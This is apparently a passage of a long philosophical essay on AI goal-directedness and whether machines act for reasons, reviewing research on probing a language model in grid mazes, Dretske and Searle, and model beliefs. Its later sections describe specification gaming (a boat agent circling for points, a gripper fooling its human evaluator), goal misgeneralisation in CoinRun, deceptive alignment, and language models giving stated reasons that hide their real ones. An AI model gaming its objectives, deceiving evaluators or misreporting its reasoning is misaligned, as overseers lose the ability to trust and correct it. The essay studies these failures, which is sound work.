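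Experiments can also separate goals that usually coincide. We could offer the tennis player a choice between a safe narrow win and a risky large one. This would eliminate many possible goals, though it wouldn't identify a single true one. The objection shows that a claim about a system's goal is incomplete until we say which alternatives we compared it with, not that all such claims are equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

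A low score remains hard to interpret. As MacDermott and colleagues concede, a system may be pursuing an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

### A language model in a maze

A system can also fail because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish this from not pursuing the goal by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open to maze-like.

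The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and more crowded. In the 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the map.

Some grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games.

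The key and door are also relevant to the adaptation test. The model learned from the prompt what they did and acted accordingly without retraining, which a frozen Go network could not do. A closer version of the test would be to tell the model that "up" now moves it down and see whether it reverses its moves.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers used to extract information from the model's internal activations. Using activations recorded before the model began to reason, a probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was much worse at finding walls.

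Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. They take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the recovered map. The fit to the recovered map improved when the analysis allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

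Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the map the probes recovered from 75% to 60%, but raised a probe's accuracy in predicting the next move from 42% to 66%. Before reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is weak evidence of a plan.

Reading information from a network does not show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to match a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They therefore leave open whether the maps they recovered cause the model's behaviour.

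Arghal and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Everitt and others account for ability differently, by comparing what a language model does on a task with what it could do given its measured abilities. A capable model that doesn't try therefore gets a low score. The study found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from performance.

Later work has moved towards tests that regulators could use. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), Chiappetta and Mahari propose a Functional Intentionality Test based on American case law and philosophical accounts of intent. It scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence, and is meant to show where a system needs stronger oversight. They leave further validation to future work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the score for purpose depends partly on whether a system keeps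 its goal when someone tries to redirect it. A look-up table would do well on that part of the test because no argument can change its entries. The result would therefore mean little without evidence that the system could have responded to the attempt.

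## Whether a machine can act for reasons

On the fourth reading, machines have always acted for reasons, and acting for reasons takes more than making the right moves. A look-up table of winning chess moves plays exactly as a player who wants to win would play, yet few people would say that it moves a bishop for a reason. The essay *two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. The table's moves are reasonable because whoever compiled it chose good ones, but the table itself makes no judgement about them.

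### Process, consistency and fitness

The zoologist Alex Kacelnik observed in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006) that different disciplines define rationality differently. Philosophers and psychologists call an action rational when it comes from reasoning. Economists look at whether choices are consistent. Biologists look at fitness, meaning how well behaviour spreads an animal's genes in the conditions in which its species evolved. A newly hatched cuckoo increases its fitness by heaving its host's eggs out of the nest, but nobody supposes that it reasons about doing so.

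Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two colleagues with showing that the economists' consistency axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. A bird with circular preferences among three equally nourishing berries may thrive, whereas consistently preferring a poisonous berry would soon kill it.

Machines have no genes, so the nearest equivalent of fitness is how well a machine does the job people keep it for. If we use this in place of fitness, a machine can easily pass one standard and fail another.

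| Machine | Does it reason? | Are its choices consistent? | Does it do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, as far as it makes any | Yes, if the windows are shut |
| Look-up table of winning moves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checkers program that searches for ways to lose | Yes, if search counts as reasoning | Yes | Not if its owner wants to win |
| Language model that reasons about investments but favours whichever comes first | Perhaps | No | Perhaps, if few of the choices are close |

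The fourth reading is about process, which AI researchers often leave out when they define rationality as maximising utility. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that treating consistency axioms as the whole of human rationality redefines the term "beyond recognition". It calls for an account that keeps the connection with reason, and proposes calling machines that merely maximise utility "ethical" instead of "rational". The label is unfortunate, because the utility a machine maximises could be the number of people it injures, but the objection is fair.

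### Three tasks for a theory of rationality

In a discussion of AI, Kibble's *Communication Breakdown?* sets out three tasks that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez assigns to a theory of rationality. The theory should guide action by identifying the options that best serve an agent's preferences, given its information. It should assess action, including how well the agent gathered that information and judged the probabilities. It should also explain action by working back to the agent's beliefs and desires, or predict action from them.

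An engineer can use expected utility to guide the delivery robot's choice of route. The robot's owner can use expected utility to assess the robot, and may fault it for never checking for roadworks. But an onlooker who asks why the robot took the long route wants an explanation, and the engineer may have done the calculation instead of the robot.

Bermúdez argues that decision theory cannot perform all three tasks at once. One difficulty is the nature of utility. If utilities only summarise the robot's choices, they cannot guide or explain them. They could explain a good deal if they existed in the robot beforehand and produced its choices, but a representation theorem doesn't show that the robot has utilities of this kind.

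### The case for ascribing reasons

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, ascribed beliefs and a goal to a thermostat. It could believe that the room was too cold, too hot or all right, and its goal was that the room should be all right. He conceded that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without this, but defended including such a simple case by comparing it to 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count collections of no things or one thing, but a theory of numbers that left out 0 and 1 would be clumsy. Talk of beliefs becomes useful with complicated machines, because we often know something about what such a machine will do without knowing the details of its structure.

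Allen Newell gave the idea a more systematic form in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). Engineers describe one computer at several levels, such as its circuits and its program. Newell added a level above these, where we describe the machine only by its knowledge and goals. Behaviour at this level follows what he called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. If a route planner knows that a bridge is closed, we can predict that it will choose a route that avoids the bridge, even if we don't know how it stores the map.

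Dennett's example is a chess computer. We could try to predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). Neither is practical against a good chess computer, and an opponent does better to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, then work out its best move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He also describes a programmer who said that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". That belief was not written anywhere in the program, but the remark described its play accurately and would have helped anyone playing against it.

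These arguments all rest on the usefulness of a description, whereas Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argues from what a program does. In a narrow sense, making a decision is only arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks any card for a magician. In a broad sense, it includes investigating and evaluating the options. We can use a coin to make decisions in the narrow sense, but Samuel's checkers program makes them in the broad sense, since it evaluates its options before it moves. It evaluates them with a formula that a patient human player could also use.

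Some people would object that a decision has to be conscious. Moor replies that drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Another objection is that the computer's users are the ones who decide. Moor replies that this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Voters give a president power and use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them.

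Moor's argument is the most relevant here, because acting for reasons depends on how an action is produced. The piece count in Samuel's program helps cause its moves, but this doesn't settle whether a high count is a reason for the program or only for the person who wrote the formula.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett accepts much of this but thinks that thermostats are a poor example. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers all and only these episodes, so we learn something by saying that in each one the animal does what it thinks will provide food. A thermostat has only one way of warming a room, and its mechanism already covers every case. Vending machines are an even worse example. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* Bennett discusses a machine that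 supposedly "wants" a nickel, and points out that it never does anything because it "thinks" that this will bring it one.

Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, similarly looks for creatures that can try one means to an end, fail, and try another. Samuel's program meets this standard somewhat better than the thermostat does. A single procedure produces all its moves, but that procedure consists of comparing different means to an end, so we would mention much the same things whether we described it mechanically or in terms of goals.

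### When the prediction fails

Assuming that a machine is rational can be a good way to predict its behaviour, even if the assumption is not true in every case. Suppose an observer predicts a chess program's moves by working out the best move in each position, and is right 70 times in 100. With about 30 legal moves to choose from, guessing would be right only about three times, so the assumption is very useful. But if the observer judged the other 30 positions correctly, the program made a mistake in each of them.

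An observer who wants to keep supposing that a machine is rational can always revise the beliefs or goals they ascribe to it. Newell almost invites this, because he defines knowledge as whatever we have to ascribe to an agent for its behaviour to follow from the principle of rationality. If a program walks into a trap, we say that it did not know about the trap. No behaviour could then count as evidence against the principle, because we use the principle itself to decide what the program knows.

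Knight Capital's router shows how easily this can go wrong. Anyone who thought the router wanted to fill customers' orders would have predicted that it would stop once they were full. When it carried on, the obvious explanation was that it believed the orders were still open, but another part of Knight's system had a record that they were full. Whether "the system" knew depends on where we draw its boundary, and settling that question would not have fixed the fault. Dennett recommends dropping to the design stance or the physical stance when a machine breaks down, as Knight's staff had to do by reading the code.

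Even someone who accepts the method has to decide how much rationality it requires. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, observes that we require an agent to be rational when we explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires. We cannot require perfect rationality, because an agent that drew every conclusion from its beliefs would know whether White can force a win at chess as soon as it had learned the rules. Cherniak requires only that an agent perform some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. On this view, a machine can have beliefs and desires and still behave irrationally quite often, as people do.

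### Searle and the users

The philosopher John Searle thinks that any reasons we attribute to a machine are really our own. In his best-known argument, published in 1980, he imagines a person who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. Slips of paper covered in Chinese characters come in, and the person looks up their shapes and sends other characters out. The replies are good enough to convince Chinese speakers outside that the person knows the language, but the person is only following the rules and understands none of it. Searle concludes that following a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

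Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought or sentence is about something. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes, reports Searle's conclusion that a computer has at most derived intentionality, which its users confer on it. A shopping list, for example, is about milk only because somebody means it to be. Kibble reports that the philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar point about drones. A drone has no desires of its own and attacks a target because of the desires of the people who designed and operate it.

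In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle separates the question of whether the brain is a digital computer from the question of whether the mind is a program. He argues that a thing's physics alone cannot make it a computer, because somebody has to treat its states as symbols. This goes beyond Kripke's earlier claim that somebody has to supply the standard for what counts as a malfunction.

The course notes also describe replies by Ned Block and Margaret Boden. Block argues that the person in the room is unknowingly running a second system that does understand Chinese. Boden argues that the room must contain some understanding, however rudimentary. Searle's critics also find it suspicious that he attributes original intentionality to brains but denies it to anything that merely works like a brain.

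It is hard to settle whether a machine can act for reasons by asking what it understands, because the two sides start from opposite intuitions about Searle's Chinese room. An easier question is whether the meaning of a machine's states affects what it does. If the users of Samuel's checkers program decided to read its piece counts as share prices, the program would still make the same next move. Searle could take this as confirmation that the meaning was never in the machine.

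### Dretske's requirement

The central problem of Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is how the meaning of a belief can help to explain behaviour. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if the word had meant nothing. Beliefs might likewise cause behaviour without their meaning making any difference. Lockery and Stich illustrate the worry with a man called Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is one there. He also walks in because electrical impulses made his muscles contract, and biologists seem able to explain that without mentioning drinks. For a system to act for reasons, Dretske requires that what its internal state represents should itself help to explain the behaviour.

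His solution relies on two kinds of cause, which Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains with a thermostat. A drop in temperature is the triggering cause of the heater's coming on. The structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that a drop in temperature turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske thinks that reasons are structuring causes, and that a state becomes a belief in the following way:

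1. An internal state occurs only when some condition holds, so it indicates that condition.
2. Because it indicates the condition, learning connects it to a movement that pays off when the condition holds.
3. The state now has the function of indicating the condition. It can misrepresent, and what it indicated explains why it produces the movement.

A rat in a laboratory box gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) describes how Dretske would explain the rat's behaviour. The rat already has a perceptual state that occurs when the light is on, and conditioning connects this state to pressing the bar because it indicates the light. A thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature just as reliably, and Dretske allows that it represents the temperature. But the strip controls the boiler because a designer knew what the strip indicated and connected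 the two, so the reason for the arrangement was the designer's.

Dretske's account concedes much of what Searle says about ordinary programs and treats it as an engineering problem. In a passage quoted in *Robot Intentionality III*, he argues that a recipe for thought cannot include anyone's interpretive stance, just as a recipe for candy cannot include candy. That excludes Dennett's account, on which being a believer depends on how well the intentional stance works. Dretske's own ingredients are simple, and *Dretske's Compass* explains why he thinks even a compass has intentionality that nobody gave it, though not beliefs.

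A machine that learns its responses may pass the test that the thermostat fails. Suppose a delivery robot has a sensor state that occurs only on ice and at first has no effect on its speed. The robot loses reward whenever it slips, and after many trials the sensor state makes it slow down. No engineer built this connection. It formed because the state indicated ice, just as the rat's formed because its state indicated the light. An engineer did choose the rewards, but that doesn't set the robot apart from the rat, since an experimenter chose when the rat would be fed. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained in this way meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks that those that also search ahead in a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

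### Objections to Dretske

Stich doubts that learning can fix what a state represents. The rat's state indicates that the light is on, but also that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich can find no principle for choosing among these. In another of his cases, birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroys, which look the same, are found at one end of the birds' range but are rare in the middle. When a bird in the middle avoids a viceroy, the bird may have mistaken it for a monarch, or correctly recognised it as a monarch-or-viceroy. The thermostat's state is easier to interpret than the bird's, because we can ask the thermostat's designer what the strip is for.

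Ludwig raises three further problems. We could explain the behaviour of someone who had existed for only five minutes by citing their reasons, although they would have no history of learning. A single belief can also lead to many kinds of behaviour. If I believe you have insulted me, I may shout, plot your downfall or do nothing, so it is hard to see how the belief could consist in a connection to one type of movement. Ludwig's most serious objection is about timing. On Dretske's account, a state has the function of indicating ice only once it has begun to control behaviour, so the state's earlier correlation with ice, rather than its function, explains how it came to control behaviour.

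Dretske (1996), in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, answers a similar complaint about novel behaviour by citing a chapter of his book that extends the account. This may deal with the insult, but it doesn't address the objection about timing, which seems to merit a change in the theory. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, likewise argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, but that its failure points towards a better theory.

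The five-minute case is common in software. If an engineer copies the trained robot's program into a new robot, the new robot will slow down on ice without ever having slipped. It would be odd to say that only the original has a reason to slow down. Dretske could answer that the copy shares the original's history, because training produced the connections that were copied. If somebody typed in identical connections by luck, that program would lack this history, although it would always behave in the same way.

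Dretske requires that a state's content make a difference to what a machine does if that content is to be the machine's reason for doing it. This requirement is more convincing than his account of how it can be met. On that account, thermostats and the booksellers' pricing programs have never acted for reasons of their own, so the fourth reading is false. McCarthy would say the thermostat has beliefs, but neither his view nor Dennett's implies that a machine acts on good reasons or that it always acts on the reasons it has.

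### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Some older AI programs contain items called beliefs and desires. Kibble points out that the "beliefs" in these systems are data structures that represent aspects of the world, and doubts that they amount to the conceptual knowledge Davidson required. Language models have no parts labelled this way, so philosophers have to argue either from what the models do or from what researchers find inside them.

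In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue from behaviour that advanced language models have the full set of beliefs, desires and intentions. They take literally the claim that models answer questions and make suggestions. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing it involves believing it, and acting involves intending. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting the next token, because one could equally say that a brain is just firing neurons.

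Murray Shanahan draws the opposite conclusion in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", he says we have really asked it which words are likely to come next in text of this kind. A believer can check what it believes against the world and change its mind, which a bare language model cannot do. Shanahan allows that a larger system might, if it includes a language model and can also perceive and act. Many models now search the web and run programs, which weakens his argument as applied to them.

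Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann take a position between these in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They examined probes meant to detect whether a model believes a statement. A probe trained on simple statements did badly when "not" was added to the same statements, so the probes had not found beliefs. But they also reject the argument that models cannot have beliefs because their training rewards only prediction. Evolution rewards only reproduction, and keeping track of the truth may help with both reproduction and prediction.

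The best evidence of the kind Dretske asked for comes from experiments that change an internal state and observe the result. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found internal states that corresponded to the pieces on the board, although the model had never been shown a board. When they altered those states, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. So what the states represented seems to have affected what the model did. The maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues gave a much weaker result, because altering the recovered map seldom changed the model's moves.

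Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models have internal representations according to the main philosophical theories. Whether the models have desires is harder to establish. Desires would require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive.

A model can also state its reasons, and Moor counts justifications as evidence of competence when there is no clear record of right and wrong decisions. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and justified its advice by citing the rules that had produced it. A language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to be the ones that produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions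 whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to the next question, and defended it with arguments about the subject that almost never mentioned the pattern. This makes models' accounts of their own reasons poor evidence, but it does not show that models never act for reasons, since people also invent reasons after the event.

Shanahan and two colleagues describe a test in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model agrees to think of an object and answers a player's yes-or-no questions about it, and then the player asks what the object was. If the player regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The model had not settled on an object when it gave those answers, so the object cannot have been its reason for them. A model that writes down its choice before the first question, as many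 models now can in their reasoning, may pass the test because it can consult the note when it answers.

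## How optimising machines come to pursue unintended goals

Many people find it reassuring that a machine can only do what its designers told it to do. Ada Lovelace gave this idea its best-known form in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Strictly speaking, her remark is about what the engine is able to do, not about whether the results of our orders will be the ones we had in mind.

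### Can a machine surprise its programmer?

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) agreed that nothing Lovelace had seen gave her reason to expect originality from machines. But he rejected the stronger claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him frequently, he wrote, largely because he was careless in working out what they would do. He attributed the belief that they cannot surprise us to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its answer to a new number.

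A designer who hasn't worked out what a program will do cannot promise that it will do what is wanted. This is true even if such surprises reflect no credit on the machine, as Turing expected a critic to say, and show only that Turing himself had not done enough calculation.

Turing also explained how a machine with fixed rules can learn. Learning changes only less fundamental rules, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same while ordinary laws change. Similarly, the program that trained the delivery robot to slow down near obstacles changed the robot's parameter but did not itself change.

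### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations and may become dangerous by doing so. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had written them.

Wiener worried more about the rules by which a learning machine would count a win. A machine that learned to conduct a nuclear war would have to practise on war games, because gaining enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for victory in the game did not match what a country wanted, the machine might learn to win on points even if the country was destroyed. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he realised that he should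 have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we cannot intervene in time, we had better be sure that we have given the machine the purpose we really want.

Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* defines learning in a way that leaves room for such mistakes. Under this definition, a system learns if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion of merit, whether or not that criterion is a good one.

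Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, replied to him in *Science* in September 1960. In the abridged version in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

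Samuel was right about the procedure, since his program had no source of moves except its code, its data and the positions it met. But Wiener was also right that such a procedure can produce a result the programmer neither foresaw nor wanted.

Samuel's own program had already played aimlessly when it had two kings against one. This play followed from the scoring formula Samuel had written, but he had not intended it and changed the formula to stop it. His phrase about subsidiary intentions obscures the fact that what follows from an objective as written may differ from what its author meant.

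In a 1952 paper that Samuel quotes, Wiener himself had attributed the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". That phrase also fairly describes a badly scored war game, so Samuel could have accepted nearly everything Wiener wrote about the war game without believing that machines are like genies.

### The boat that never finished the race

The simplest way for an optimising machine to end up with an unintended goal is for its stated objective to leave something out. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, a reinforcement learning agent that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners.

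Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they used it as the reward.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

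*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces this behaviour to a badly designed shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such a reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the full course has 20 targets worth 100 points each and takes a minute, while the three targets in the lagoon reappear every five seconds. Finishing the race earns 2,000 points, while circling the lagoon for the same minute earns 300 points every five seconds, or 3,600 in total.

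A potential-based shaping reward avoids the problem. The designer gives each position a value, such as its distance along the course, and rewards the boat only for changes in that value. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that returns to its starting point gains no net reward, however many times it goes round.

A similar failure occurred when an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. A better specification would also have required the red block to be the right way up and directly above the blue one, but it is easy to forget conditions that people take for granted.

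Instead of writing a formula, designers can ask people to judge the results. OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. But people can misjudge what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object and learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it were holding the object.

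They blame these failures on the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which fits Samuel's view that whatever comes out of a machine was put in. But they add that a better algorithm can make the result worse. If the specification is slightly wrong, a very good optimiser may find an intricate way to exploit the error, while a poor one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. A weaker agent might never have learned to time its circles and might have finished the race.

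### The coin at the end of the level

A machine can also acquire an unintended goal even when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the intended goal and another goal lead to the same behaviour during training but to different behaviour later, and the system competently pursues the wrong one.

One clear experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

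The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, so it had kept the skills it learned in training.

Counting coins alone can be misleading, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

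Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not determine which goal the machine learned. Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce whichever goal is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or is achieved more often.

When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the tests. Suppose a policy that ignores the coin collects it by accident in 55% of such levels and always reaches it in the others. Its average reward is 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55) = 9.91, compared with 10 for a policy that always gets the coin. So a difference of less than 1% in reward can have a large effect on which goal the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports another replication, in which coins scattered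 over the last fifth of each training level were enough to teach the agent to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right.

The network has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor chose moves that went straight past that point, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

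In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted success equally well in training, so a designer who wanted lines and one who wanted yellow things could both have written the same reward.

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. By that definition, CoinRun's designers also misspecified the task, because they always put the coin in the same place. The distinction still matters in practice because the two failures need different remedies. The boat needed a different reward, whereas the CoinRun agent already had the right reward and needed different levels.

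### Systems that run their own search

The boat and the CoinRun agent may have learned only a set of responses. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider what would happen if training produced a system that was an optimiser as well as an optimised system. They call the training process the base optimiser and the system a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". To qualify, the system must search internally among possible outputs or plans, using an objective that it represents explicitly. Their argument that this objective may be the wrong one goes roughly as follows:

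1. Training selects systems that score well on the base objective, which the programmers specify.
2. On some tasks, planning is a good way to score well, so training may select a system that plans.
3. The programmers do not specify the objective by which this system compares its plans. It can be any objective that leads to good scores in training.
4. Once training is over, the system's choices depend on its own objective and no longer on the base objective.
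5. If the two objectives agree only in the training environment, the system may therefore work competently towards the wrong result elsewhere.

Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to reach something red will go to the red objects. A wall may stop an agent that has only learned to walk towards red things in view, but one that searches among plans can find a way round the wall. The wrong objective is therefore more dangerous in a system that can plan.

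Hubinger and colleagues compare gradient descent to evolution, which selects organisms for spreading their genes. Human brains plan, but mostly for other goals, and some people decide not to have children. The researchers concede that the comparison would not hold up under intense scrutiny and offer it mainly as an illustration. It shows that a selection process can produce planners whose goals differ from what it selects for, but not that gradient descent will do so.

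"Risks from Learned Optimization" also discusses deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser learns what the base objective is and pursues it only as a means to its own ends. Such a system might perform perfectly in training only while that served its goals, so its good results would not be evidence that it had the intended goal.

These claims are harder to test than whether a boat is going in circles. Some networks already searched in 2019, such as TreeQN, which plans by exploring a tree of possible futures, but its designers had built the search in. CoinRun does not show that a network learned to search, since a policy can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. To demonstrate the whole argument, researchers would have to find a process inside a trained network that compares candidates, identify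 the quantity by which it ranks them, and show that changing this quantity changes what the network does.

The 2026 maze study by Arghal and colleagues found only weak signs of planning and did not identify an objective inside the network that differed from the task in the prompt. The 2025 study by Everitt and others measured behaviour, so it could not show an internal search either.

A model that reasons in text may write out several plans and choose one, which is a search in the ordinary sense. But its criterion may simply be the user's request, and the text may not show what decided the choice. Unintended behaviour in the models of 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle whether models learn to optimise unintended objectives, because it can arise without any search. On this evidence, the case that they do still depends mainly on the 2019 argument, whereas researchers have directly observed specification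 gaming and goal misgeneralisation in simple games.

### Pursuing the wrong goal or failing at the right one

A machine that produces the wrong result may simply have failed. We have grounds for saying that it pursues an unintended goal if it stays competent and its behaviour keeps leading to the same unintended result when the obstacles change. A delivery van that breaks down outside a bakery was not trying to reach it, but a van that drives there from every depot in the city and takes a detour when a road is closed is probably trying to reach the bakery.

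Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and agent descriptions predict its behaviour better on average than device descriptions do. Langosco's team checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path.

| Path | Probability of being an agent |
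|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is where it was in training | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless they happen to meet a memorised route | 0.07 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The second path earns little reward but clearly heads for a particular place, so it counts as goal misgeneralisation. The third shows a loss of skill. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the results show only that the definition handles clear cases correctly. They acknowledge that the calculations it requires would be impractical in large environments.

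The boat doesn't fit the formal definition, because it earned a great deal of reward. It can still meet the two conditions, since they concern what the designers wanted, not what the reward function rewarded. The boat was certainly competent, and it returned to its circle after fires and collisions, which suggests that it wasn't repeating a fixed sequence of moves. But OpenAI's account does not mention anyone moving the targets or blocking the lagoon. If the boat had then found another group of targets, that would have been fairly good evidence that it was pursuing targets, whereas circling in an empty lagoon would have shown that it had learned a routine that happened to score well. Without such a test, we can only infer that the boat probably meets the second condition.

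CoinRun is a better example of a machine pursuing an unintended goal because the test levels varied. The agent got past new arrangements of obstacles and still ended up on the right. When the wall no longer stopped it, it went further right. However, a short list of responses, "run right and jump when something is in the way", might predict its behaviour almost as well as a goal would.

In a maze experiment from the same paper, the agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. This is harder to explain by a simple rule such as "move up and right", which would not be enough to reach the corner because the path often leads down or to the left for a while.

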